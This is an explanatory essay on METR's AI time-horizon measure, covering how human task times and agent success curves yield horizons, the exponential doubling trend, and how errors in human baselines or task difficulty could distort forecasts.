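# Whether the AI time-horizon trend can be extrapolated when the tasks behind it change in difficulty

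## How a time horizon is measured and a trend drawn through it

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do by how long the same work takes people. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how much the most capable AI models can do on their own, developed the measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and reported that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has kept adding models to its chart of this trend, which Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the most famous chart in AI. Many forecasts of AI progress extend the line on that chart.

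### Timing people, then running agents

The measurement starts with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that both people and AI systems attempt. METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular-dynamics simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a Python script to convert data files, inferring the conversion rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The last seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. A program, rather than a human judge, scores every task.

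METR hires skilled people to do the tasks and times them. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful baseline times. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Failed attempts are excluded, and only 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Another 21 HCAST tasks had no baselines, so researchers estimated their lengths. Kwa and colleagues use these estimates like measured lengths in the rest of the calculation, which matters more as the tasks get longer.

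An agent is an AI model plus the software, often called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, look at the results and continue until it is done. Each agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six on METR's web page of current values, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR scores each attempt as either a success or a failure. To succeed on an HCAST task, the agent has to reach the target score the human was working towards. On a RE-Bench task, it has to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

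METR then has each agent's success rate on each task, along with the task's length. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. When Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates across all their models, the logarithm of task length accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in success between tasks.

### The success curve and its crossing points

For each agent separately, METR then fits a success curve, which gives the agent's probability of success p on a task of length t:

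log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, equal to 1 when p is 50% and to 4 when p is 80%, and the logarithm on the left is the natural one. The number b is the amount by which the log-odds drop each time the task gets twice as long. With t in minutes, a is the log-odds on a one-minute task. A logistic regression picks the a and b that best match the agent's record of successes and failures, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. (Kwa and colleagues write the same curve with the horizon h as a parameter, which amounts to replacing a by b · log₂(h).)

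The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. At that point the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so a = b · log₂(t). Hence log₂(t) = a/b, and

50% time horizon = 2^(a/b)

The 80% time horizon follows in the same way. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386, so the horizon is 2^((a − 1.386)/b).

For a hypothetical agent with fitted values a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, a/b is 7, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. For the 80% horizon, the exponent is (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6 = 4.69, which gives about 26 minutes. The agent succeeds 77% of the time on a 32-minute task, two doublings below the 50% horizon, and 23% of the time on a 512-minute task, two doublings above it.

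So the same agent has a horizon of two hours at 50% reliability and less than half an hour at 80%. This fivefold difference is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two horizons are not independent measurements, because a and b determine both. In a January 2026 note published by METR, one of the paper's main authors points out that if an agent gets better at tasks far above its horizon, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the agent's 80% horizon can go down.

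The curve also assumes that each doubling of task length lowers an agent's log-odds of success by the same amount. This is roughly right over the whole range but wrong in places. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between tasks of under a minute and the rest, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI difficulty, meaning how hard tasks are for the agents, hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

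METR uses a bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for each horizon. It randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It mostly reflects how much the horizon might have differed with another set of tasks of the same kind.

### What a horizon is not

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take a human. The most common misreading is that they refer to how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent might finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time or fail at it after much longer. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

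An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon on the first suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore depends as much on the mix of two-hour tasks as on the agent.

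Time horizons are measured mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, each with complete instructions and a score that a program can compute, so they do not describe jobs in general. Task lengths come from timing people who are new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knows the project may be much quicker. When METR tested this on issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. So even in software, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

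### The line through the horizons

Release dates have played no part so far. Each agent's a and b come from its own runs, and if someone shuffled the dates at which the models came out, every horizon would stay where it was. The dates enter in a second, separate regression, where METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they appeared and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

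log₂(horizon) = c + m/d

Here m is the number of months since a starting date, c is the line's value at that date, and d is the doubling time, the number of months the frontier horizon takes to double.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale is an exponential, and this one is a regularity that METR observed in the data. The success curve uses a logarithm of task length, but this does not require later models to have longer horizons, or horizons to grow by a constant factor. Horizons might have levelled off, or grown by the same number of minutes each year. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic fits, and the exponential fitted much better. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds and o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, which makes nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. The line fitted through all the frontier models gave a doubling time of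 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The trend could break next year even if the measurements are sound. Kwa and colleagues suggest that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it, and that AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up.

They also trust the slope more than any single point. Tasks of equal length differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises all agents' horizons together, which shifts the line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this for one kind of error, finding that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The argument requires the error to be about the same size for old and new agents, because an error that grows with task length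 changes the slope.

The table gives frontier horizons from GPT-4 onward. The first five values come from January, when METR (2026) released TH1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 is the one Cotra (2026) quotes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last comes from METR's page of current values.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Before or after the March 2026 correction |
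|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | after |
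| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours | after |

METR made the correction on March 3, 2026, to fix a mistake in the regularization of its fits, the penalty that keeps a curve from running to extremes when there are few data points. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note from the same month, reports that the fix lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. The older values are therefore not strictly comparable with the last two rows, but the difference is small against a rise from minutes to half a day. The width of the intervals matters more, since the upper end is about four times the lower for GPT-4 and more than twelve times for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee explains that measuring a horizon requires tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

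### From a doubling time to a forecast

Extending the line takes one multiplication. If the frontier horizon is H today and the doubling time is d months, then after m months it is

H · 2^(m/d)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times in two years, a factor of 64, and reach 768 hours in February 2028. That is about four and a half months of one person's work, since Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will double only 3.4 times, a factor of just under 11, and reach about 129 hours, a little over three working weeks.

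Either the four-month or the seven-month doubling time could reasonably be called "the trend". METR's January 2026 fit gives a doubling time of 196.5 days (six and a half months) for the whole series since 2019, 131 days (a bit over four months) for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. From the same starting point, a horizon that doubles every four months would be six times as long after two years as one that doubles every seven months, and 35 times as long after four years.

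An error in the starting point shifts every milestone by the same amount of time, whether the milestone is two years off or ten. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 6 hours instead of 12, every later value on the line is halved, and each milestone arrives one doubling time late, which is four or seven months depending on which doubling time is used. A large error in the starting point can therefore do little harm to a forecast, whereas even a modest error in the growth rate can make it badly wrong.

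Forecasters reason this way. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about five hours and the long-run rate at slightly under two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent rate looked faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and by early March she judged her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the exact figure literally. Kwa and colleagues had projected that their trend line would reach a horizon of one working month in about mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They added that this interval left out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real work, the sources of most of their uncertainty.

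An agent's crossing point depends mainly on the tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because tasks it always passes or always fails do little to locate it. GPT-2's two-second horizon thus rests on single-step tasks, which people had timed, and METR still uses the values from the first suite for GPT-2 and other pre-2023 models. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rests on tasks of many hours. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated.

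METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The oldest and newest points on the trend line are now based on different tasks, whose lengths METR established in different ways. Whether the trend can be extrapolated depends on how much of the slope between those points comes from improvement in the agents and how much comes from the change in tasks.

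## How errors in the human times of long tasks affect the trend

If METR's estimates of how long its longest tasks take humans are wrong, the horizons of the newest agents are wrong too. Whether the doubling time is also wrong depends on how the error changes with task length. Simple algebra shows which errors don't invalidate a forecast.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

Call the number METR uses for a task its recorded length. The true length is the geometric mean time that a large group of the same kind of professionals would need if all of them finished. Suppose that the two differ by the same factor k on every task:

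true length = k × recorded length

Multiplying every task's human time by the same factor k multiplies every horizon by k, because each agent still passes and fails the same tasks. With k = 0.5, GPT-5's horizon falls from 214 to 107 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 320 to 160, so the trend line drops by one doubling but keeps its slope. Even a tenfold error, which is 3.3 doublings, moves a forecast date by only 13 months if horizons double every four months, or 23 months if they double every seven.

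Now let the error grow with the length of the task:

true length = k × (recorded length)^g

If g is below 1, the recorded lengths exaggerate how much longer the long tasks are than the short ones. If g is above 1, they understate it. The logarithm of an agent's true horizon is then log₂(k) plus g times the logarithm of its recorded horizon. The trend line of the previous section was log₂(recorded horizon) = c + m/d, where m counts months and d is the doubling time, so

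log₂(true horizon) = log₂(k) + g·c + m·(g/d)

The factor k appears only in the constant term. The coefficient on months is now g/d instead of 1/d, so the true doubling time is d/g.

If g = 0.8, a recorded doubling time of four months corresponds to a true doubling time of five months. In two years the horizon then doubles 4.8 times instead of six, and grows 28-fold instead of 64-fold. An agent that starts with a 12-hour horizon reaches 334 hours, about two months of one person's work, instead of the 768 hours given by the uncorrected trend. The table shows the results for other values of g, with the same recorded doubling time.

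| g | True length of a task recorded as 64 hours, if 8-hour tasks are right | True doubling time | True growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 hours | 5.0 months | 28-fold |
| 0.9 | 52 hours | 4.4 months | 42-fold |
| 1 | 64 hours | 4.0 months | 64-fold |
| 1.1 | 79 hours | 3.6 months | 97-fold |
| 1.25 | 108 hours | 3.2 months | 181-fold |

An expert's estimate of 64 hours for a task that takes 52 is good by most standards, but if the error keeps growing at that rate as tasks get longer, it removes a third of the growth over two years. Across the whole suite, the same values of g require much larger errors. With g = 0.8 and one-minute tasks recorded correctly, a task recorded as 16 hours would really take about four.

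The error need not run through the whole range, however. METR timed people on most of its shorter tasks and estimated most of the longer ones, so let the lengths up to 8 hours be right and let g = 0.8 apply only above that. The line through agents with horizons below 8 hours then has the correct slope. But when the recorded horizon rises from 8 to 64 hours, the true one rises from 8 to about 42. At four months per recorded doubling this takes a year, in which the true horizon doubles 2.4 times, or once every five months. Real progress has slowed while the line on the chart stays straight. If real progress had kept to four months, the chart would have bent upward to a doubling every 3.2 months, and forecasters would have seen an acceleration that never happened. (In practice the change would be less abrupt, because METR fits one curve to all tasks, and an agent with a five-hour horizon already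 owes part of its value to tasks above 8 hours.)

If experts overstate the human time for every long task by a factor of two, the chart shows one extra doubling as agents move from tasks with measured times to tasks with estimated ones. A trend fitted across this transition is too steep, but one fitted only to data after it has the correct slope.

Slope errors have occurred in practice. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from open-source software projects, using annotators' guesses of how long an engineer would need for each. Horizons on these issues doubled about every 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Compared with the times of Kwa and colleagues' own contractors, the annotators' guesses were too low, most of all for the easiest issues. This makes the horizons of older, weaker models look too short, which shortens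 the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues offer this only as a possible cause of the gap, but if it were the whole explanation, g would be about 0.5.

METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting is a smaller example. It reduced recent horizons by up to 20% and, according to METR, older ones by less. The recorded horizon doubled six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Reducing only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by about 5%.

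### Random errors

Some recorded lengths will be too long and others too short by chance. Take the hypothetical agent of the previous section, with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and a slope b of 0.6, and suppose that at every recorded length, half of the tasks really take a quarter of that length and the other half take four times that length. The tasks recorded as 32 minutes are then a mixture of 8-minute tasks, where the agent succeeds 92% of the time, and 128-minute tasks, where it succeeds 50% of the time. Its success rate on the mixture is 71%, compared with 77% on tasks that really take 32 minutes. The errors don't change its success rate on tasks recorded as 128 minutes, and they raise it from 23% to 29% on tasks recorded as 512 minutes.

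The 50% horizon therefore stays the same, but the success curve around it becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon drops from 26 minutes to about 16. Random errors in the human times make agents look less reliable than they are. If the errors are larger on long tasks, they understate the 80% horizons of newer agents more, and the estimated 80% trend is too slow.

The errors cancel less completely at the long end of the suite. METR has many tasks under 8 hours, few above that, and hardly any over 30 hours. A task recorded as 30 hours is therefore more likely to be a shorter task whose time was overestimated than a longer one whose time was underestimated. On average, chance errors overstate the length of the longest tasks, which works like a g below 1.

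To test how noise in the human times affects the trend, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor, drawn from the spread they had seen among people's times, and recalculated the date at which the trend reaches a one-month horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times. The January 2026 METR note describes the effect on the results as minimal. The test covers only errors that are independent from task to task, so it can't detect whether estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

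### How METR arrives at a task's length

A measured length typically comes from about four attempts, according to Fithian, and METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful ones. The ordinary average would give lengths about 25% greater, by an estimate in METR's January note, because a single slow person raises it more. Using it would shift the whole trend without changing its growth rate, as long as people's times vary equally widely on short and long tasks.

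When METR cannot get usable human times for a task, for instance because too few people succeed, an expert estimates how long the task takes. According to Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 have lengths estimated this way. They include 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks.

The first suite had 14 long tasks, 6 of them with measured human times. The second had more than twice as many long tasks, but only 5 with measured times. METR's account of the change reports that it also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks.

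The additional long tasks made the published intervals narrower. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times. But the bootstrap behind these intervals resamples tasks and runs while keeping each task's length fixed, so a task that an expert guessed would take 16 hours narrows the interval just as much as one on which people spent 16 hours. Part of the gain in precision therefore depends on the accuracy of the experts' estimates.

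Measuring more of these times is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and he doubts that many experienced programmers would accept work that might require them to quit their jobs. Since about half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks failed, two usable times would require around four attempts and $32,000. In the LessWrong discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, one commenter writes that the existing baselines, though incomplete, took several researcher-years, and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix how they estimated difficulty and timed people for TH2, the suite of November 2026.

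METR argues in its January note that even an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time very little, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. The arithmetic supports this for the full range. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If METR overstates the human times of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, 12.3 doublings remain, and the doubling time is 8% longer than it seemed.

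The same note also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. The suite's wide range of task lengths does not protect against this, because a single year contains only a few doublings. The recorded horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

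If errors in the long tasks make Opus 4.5's horizon twice what it should be, and Sonnet's value is right, the true growth is 1.4 doublings, or one every 6.4 months, which is close to the old seven-month trend. If Opus 4.5's horizon should instead be twice as long as recorded, the doubling time for 2025 was 2.6 months. The actual error is probably smaller, since a five-hour horizon also depends on tasks of a few hours, most of which people did complete while being timed. This is much less reassuring for agents with horizons of 12 hours or more.

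### Which way the biases push

Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in 4 hours, another in 9, and two give up after 12. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is 6 hours. If the other two failed because the task was too long for them, each would have needed more than 12 hours, and the geometric mean for all four would be at least about 8.5 hours. METR acknowledged in its January note that treating failures as evidence that a task takes longer would increase the lengths. It left them out because people often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant to the task, and such failures are weak evidence of how long the task takes.

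This bias probably grows with task length. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the single-step tasks, but in only 51% of attempts at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Discarding failures therefore hardly changes the recorded lengths of the tasks that determine GPT-2's time horizon, but could substantially shorten those that determine recent agents' horizons. If so, g would be above 1, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the recorded one. When half of the people fail a task, those who finish are also likely to be more able than average, which further shortens its recorded length.

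It is harder to tell whether missing context makes the trend look too fast or too slow. For a forecast about experienced staff, the recorded task lengths are too long, as the comparison between contractors and METR's own maintainers showed. If newcomers lose a fixed amount of time learning the project, say 20 minutes, that triples the time for a task that takes an insider 10 minutes but adds only 3% to one that takes 10 hours. Growth measured in insiders' time would then be faster than the chart shows. If newcomers instead fall further behind as a project gets larger, because each wrong assumption takes them longer to fix, growth in insiders' time would be slower. METR's comparison covered too few issues to establish which pattern prevails across the range of task lengths.

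Weak motivation on long tasks can also bias the recorded times in either direction. A person who loses interest but still finishes takes longer, which overstates the task's length. If the person gives up, METR discards the attempt, which makes the task look shorter. An alternative measure shows how much motivation can matter to the estimated trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses that of METR's human participants. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. METR gives little weight to its data on human success rates, on the grounds that participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks.

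The objection is strong because the measure is very sensitive to the human success rate. One of its results is in the title of a LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. In the comments, a defender of the measure acknowledges that if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes, although the projected date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026. METR's 50% horizon is far less sensitive because it doesn't use the human success rate, but it would still be affected if poor motivation changed how long people took when they succeeded.

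### A reanalysis that treats human times as uncertain

On 29 November 2026 ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that quantifies several of these errors. METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known. The reanalysis includes the uncertainty from small numbers of attempts, failed attempts, and METR's rough estimates for tasks where nobody succeeded, and carries it through to the horizons and doubling times. The code is public, and ErnestScribbler says AI wrote practically all of it.

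Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. If the doubling time is four months, a 10% change makes it 3.6 or 4.4 months, and the horizon grows about 100-fold or 44-fold over two years, compared with 64-fold. That range is wide, but the effect on dates is mild. Growth from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes 15 months with a four-month doubling time, and a 10% change in the doubling time moves the arrival date by about six weeks.

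The horizons themselves moved more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, which brings every milestone forward by six weeks to just over two months at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people. This raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put Claude Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. A uniform error of that size would delay or advance a forecast by just under five months.

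ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened METR's confidence intervals by 14%. An earlier Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treated the human times as known because its author lacked the raw data. It warned that its intervals were therefore too narrow, which "could be a big deal". ErnestScribbler's result suggests that the effect on the width of METR's own intervals is fairly small, but the two analyses use different statistical models, so the 14% doesn't apply directly to the earlier one.

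ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the available data could not test for. That would be natural, since a weak programmer is unlikely to finish a difficult machine-learning task at all. It would also produce a slope error, because the recorded times would understate an average professional's times more as tasks got harder. Suppose that average professionals set the times for one-hour tasks, and that people who work twice as fast set the times for eight-hour tasks. An average professional would need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. METR would then record three doublings of task length where there were really four, so g would be 4/3 and a four-month doubling time would really be three months.

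In this case the chart would understate progress, as it does when METR discards failures on hard tasks. It would overstate progress mainly if experts guessed too high on long tasks. Varying each guess independently, even over a wide range of plausible values, does little to test whether the guesses tend to err in the same direction. The finding that doubling times change by less than 10% is good evidence that noise and the treatment of failures have little effect on the trend, but it is weaker evidence about the estimated tasks, because their true lengths are unknown.

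### Who the timed people were

Witkin makes a more fundamental complaint about the baselines in *Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 essay. METR recruited HCAST's human participants mainly through its staff's professional networks. The 140 participants made 563 attempts, which Witkin estimates left about three completion times from successful attempts per task. He calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalize from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers as a whole, let alone to humans in general.

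Timing only a few people per task is a less serious problem than their shared background. If one person's time typically differs from the average by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of three people's times is off by a factor of about 1.6. That is a large error for a single task, but across 30 tasks with independent errors, the average error shrinks to about 9%. Adding tasks does not reduce the error from a shared background. If everyone METR knows works faster than the typical engineer, all the recorded task lengths are too short for typical engineers.

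Witkin also objects to how participants were paid. They received $50–100 an hour, so they earned more the longer they took. Those who succeeded could also earn a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time participants spent on the task, and the fastest to succeed could earn a further bonus of the full hourly rate times that average. With a rate of $50 and an average of four hours, someone who finishes first in three hours earns $450, and someone who succeeds in five hours without being the fastest earns $350. The bonus for speed therefore gives a reason to hurry only to people with a real chance of finishing first, while anyone else earns $50 more by taking another hour.

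So Witkin is right that the scheme gave many participants a reason to work slowly, which would make the recorded lengths too long. But both bonuses, and the gain from working, say, 20% more slowly, grow in proportion to the average time. Someone who responds only to the money has the same reason to work slowly on a one-hour task as on a 16-hour one. The pay scheme would then mostly produce an error in level, lengthening the recorded times of short and long tasks by a similar proportion. Only boredom, fatigue or other demands on people's time would make the error worse on long tasks.

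METR's January note comes closest to a reply, although it does not mention Witkin. The note agrees that the composition of the group matters, and says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's participants. It defends the choices as reasonable and treats consistency as most important. According to the note, the study aimed to estimate the slope of the long-run trend and the date it reaches one month, and the exact horizon of any one model is unimportant for these estimates.

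The two are largely arguing about different quantities. Witkin's criticism is a reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an ordinary engineer's work. It would cast doubt on the growth rate only if the differences between METR's participants and ordinary engineers changed with task length, and recruiting through one network doesn't by itself cause that. In a comment at Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin also responds to the argument that other benchmarks show similar trends. He says annotators guessed many of the human times on those benchmarks too, so the trends may agree because they share errors. SWE-bench Verified gives this some support, since guessed times probably steepened its slope.

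METR already has records that could settle some of the dispute. Its 140 participants did about four tasks each, so many tasks have people in common. Analysts could use this overlap to estimate each person's speed and each task's length together, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. If the people who did the long tasks were faster than others on the tasks they share, METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and the size of the difference would show how far to correct the slope. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

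Checking the estimated lengths of the 26 long tasks in TH1.1 that have them requires timing more people, but only on a sample of the tasks. If people's times and experts' guesses are each typically off by a factor of about two, timing two successful attempts at each of ten of these tasks would show the average error in the guesses to within roughly a third. That would be enough to detect the twofold overestimate that could account for most of the apparent acceleration in 2025.

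## Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

Even if METR knew exactly how long every task takes people, its chart would count going from 3 to 6 minutes as the same advance as going from 10 to 20 hours, because each is one doubling. The two advances are equal for an agent only if each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount, as METR's success curve assumes. This is not guaranteed, because ten extra hours of human work can consist of routine steps that an agent handles easily or of a single problem that it cannot solve.

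### Placing tasks on a scale of AI difficulty

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested the assumption in October 2026 on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They borrowed their approach from educational testing, where statisticians work out how hard an exam question is from who gets it right. Each task i has a latent difficulty θᵢ, which nobody observes directly but which they infer from the pattern of successes and failures. Each agent j has an ability aⱼ. The probability p that the agent succeeds on the task then follows from

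log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ − β · θᵢ

where β is the same for all agents. If θ were simply log₂ of the task's length, this would be METR's success curve with one slope for everybody. Nguyen and Fithian let the difficulty be

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + individual effect

Here f is a smooth curve that can bend but never falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks share a family effect, and the individual effect covers anything else that makes a task harder or easier than expected for its length. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the difficulties and re-estimating f from them. If METR's assumption were right, the fitted f would be a straight line.

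The model also gives less weight to repeated runs of one agent on one task, because they tend to end the same way. If outcomes depended only on the task's length and the runs were otherwise independent, about 60% of agent–task pairs would show all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. Many runs on one task therefore provide less information about an agent than the same number of runs on different tasks.

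A flexible curve always fits the data behind it better than a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the models on held-out tasks. They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. They graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, under which stating the true probability gives the best average score. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, a prediction of 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while a prediction of 90% gets 0.25. They also used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and two scores based only on whether successes and failures fall on the right side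 of the predicted 50% or 80% horizon.

These four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, gave 12 comparisons between the new model and METR's curve with a shared slope, which METR had already found to predict better than separate slopes. The new model had the better average in all 12, as did a simpler version without the family and individual effects. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual agents, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for a bend in f comes from the pooled results.

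### What the flat stretch does to the trend

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By the same reasoning, doubling the horizon from 3 to 6 minutes is a smaller advance than doubling it from 10 to 20 hours.

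They also show this by plotting the success probability of successive agents on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the curves are far apart, length strongly predicts whether an agent will complete a task. The curves for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so an agent with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

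One possible cause is the time people spend on things other than the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. A 12-minute task can therefore involve less actual work than a 5-minute one, with 3 minutes compared to nearly 4.

The recalculated horizons differ most for GPT-4-era agents, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the old and new success curves nearly coincide. The flat stretch is therefore only weak evidence against the recent values on METR's chart, but it affects how to interpret the line connecting them to the older ones.

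The time horizon doubled six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about three of those doublings, from 3.5 to 30 minutes, lie in the flat stretch. If agents had gained ability at a steady pace, their true horizons would have grown quickly through this stretch and more slowly afterwards. A line fitted to those horizons over the whole period would be too steep for the later growth.

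METR's chart shows little of this because its success curves smooth over both the flat stretch and the jump. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of AI ability to the units of METR's chart, the estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own model did. So the chart tracks ability well, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about the same gain in the log-odds of success on any given task. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

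The flat stretch also does not explain the apparent acceleration. Recorded horizons doubled about every 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 3.7 months during 2025. Crossing a flat stretch would have produced fast growth first and slower growth later.

Extending the trend line predicts AI ability, which a forecaster must still convert into human hours. METR's tasks stop at 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why f, the relationship between human time and difficulty, should stay linear for longer tasks, and they warn that it may again be unusually flat or steep.

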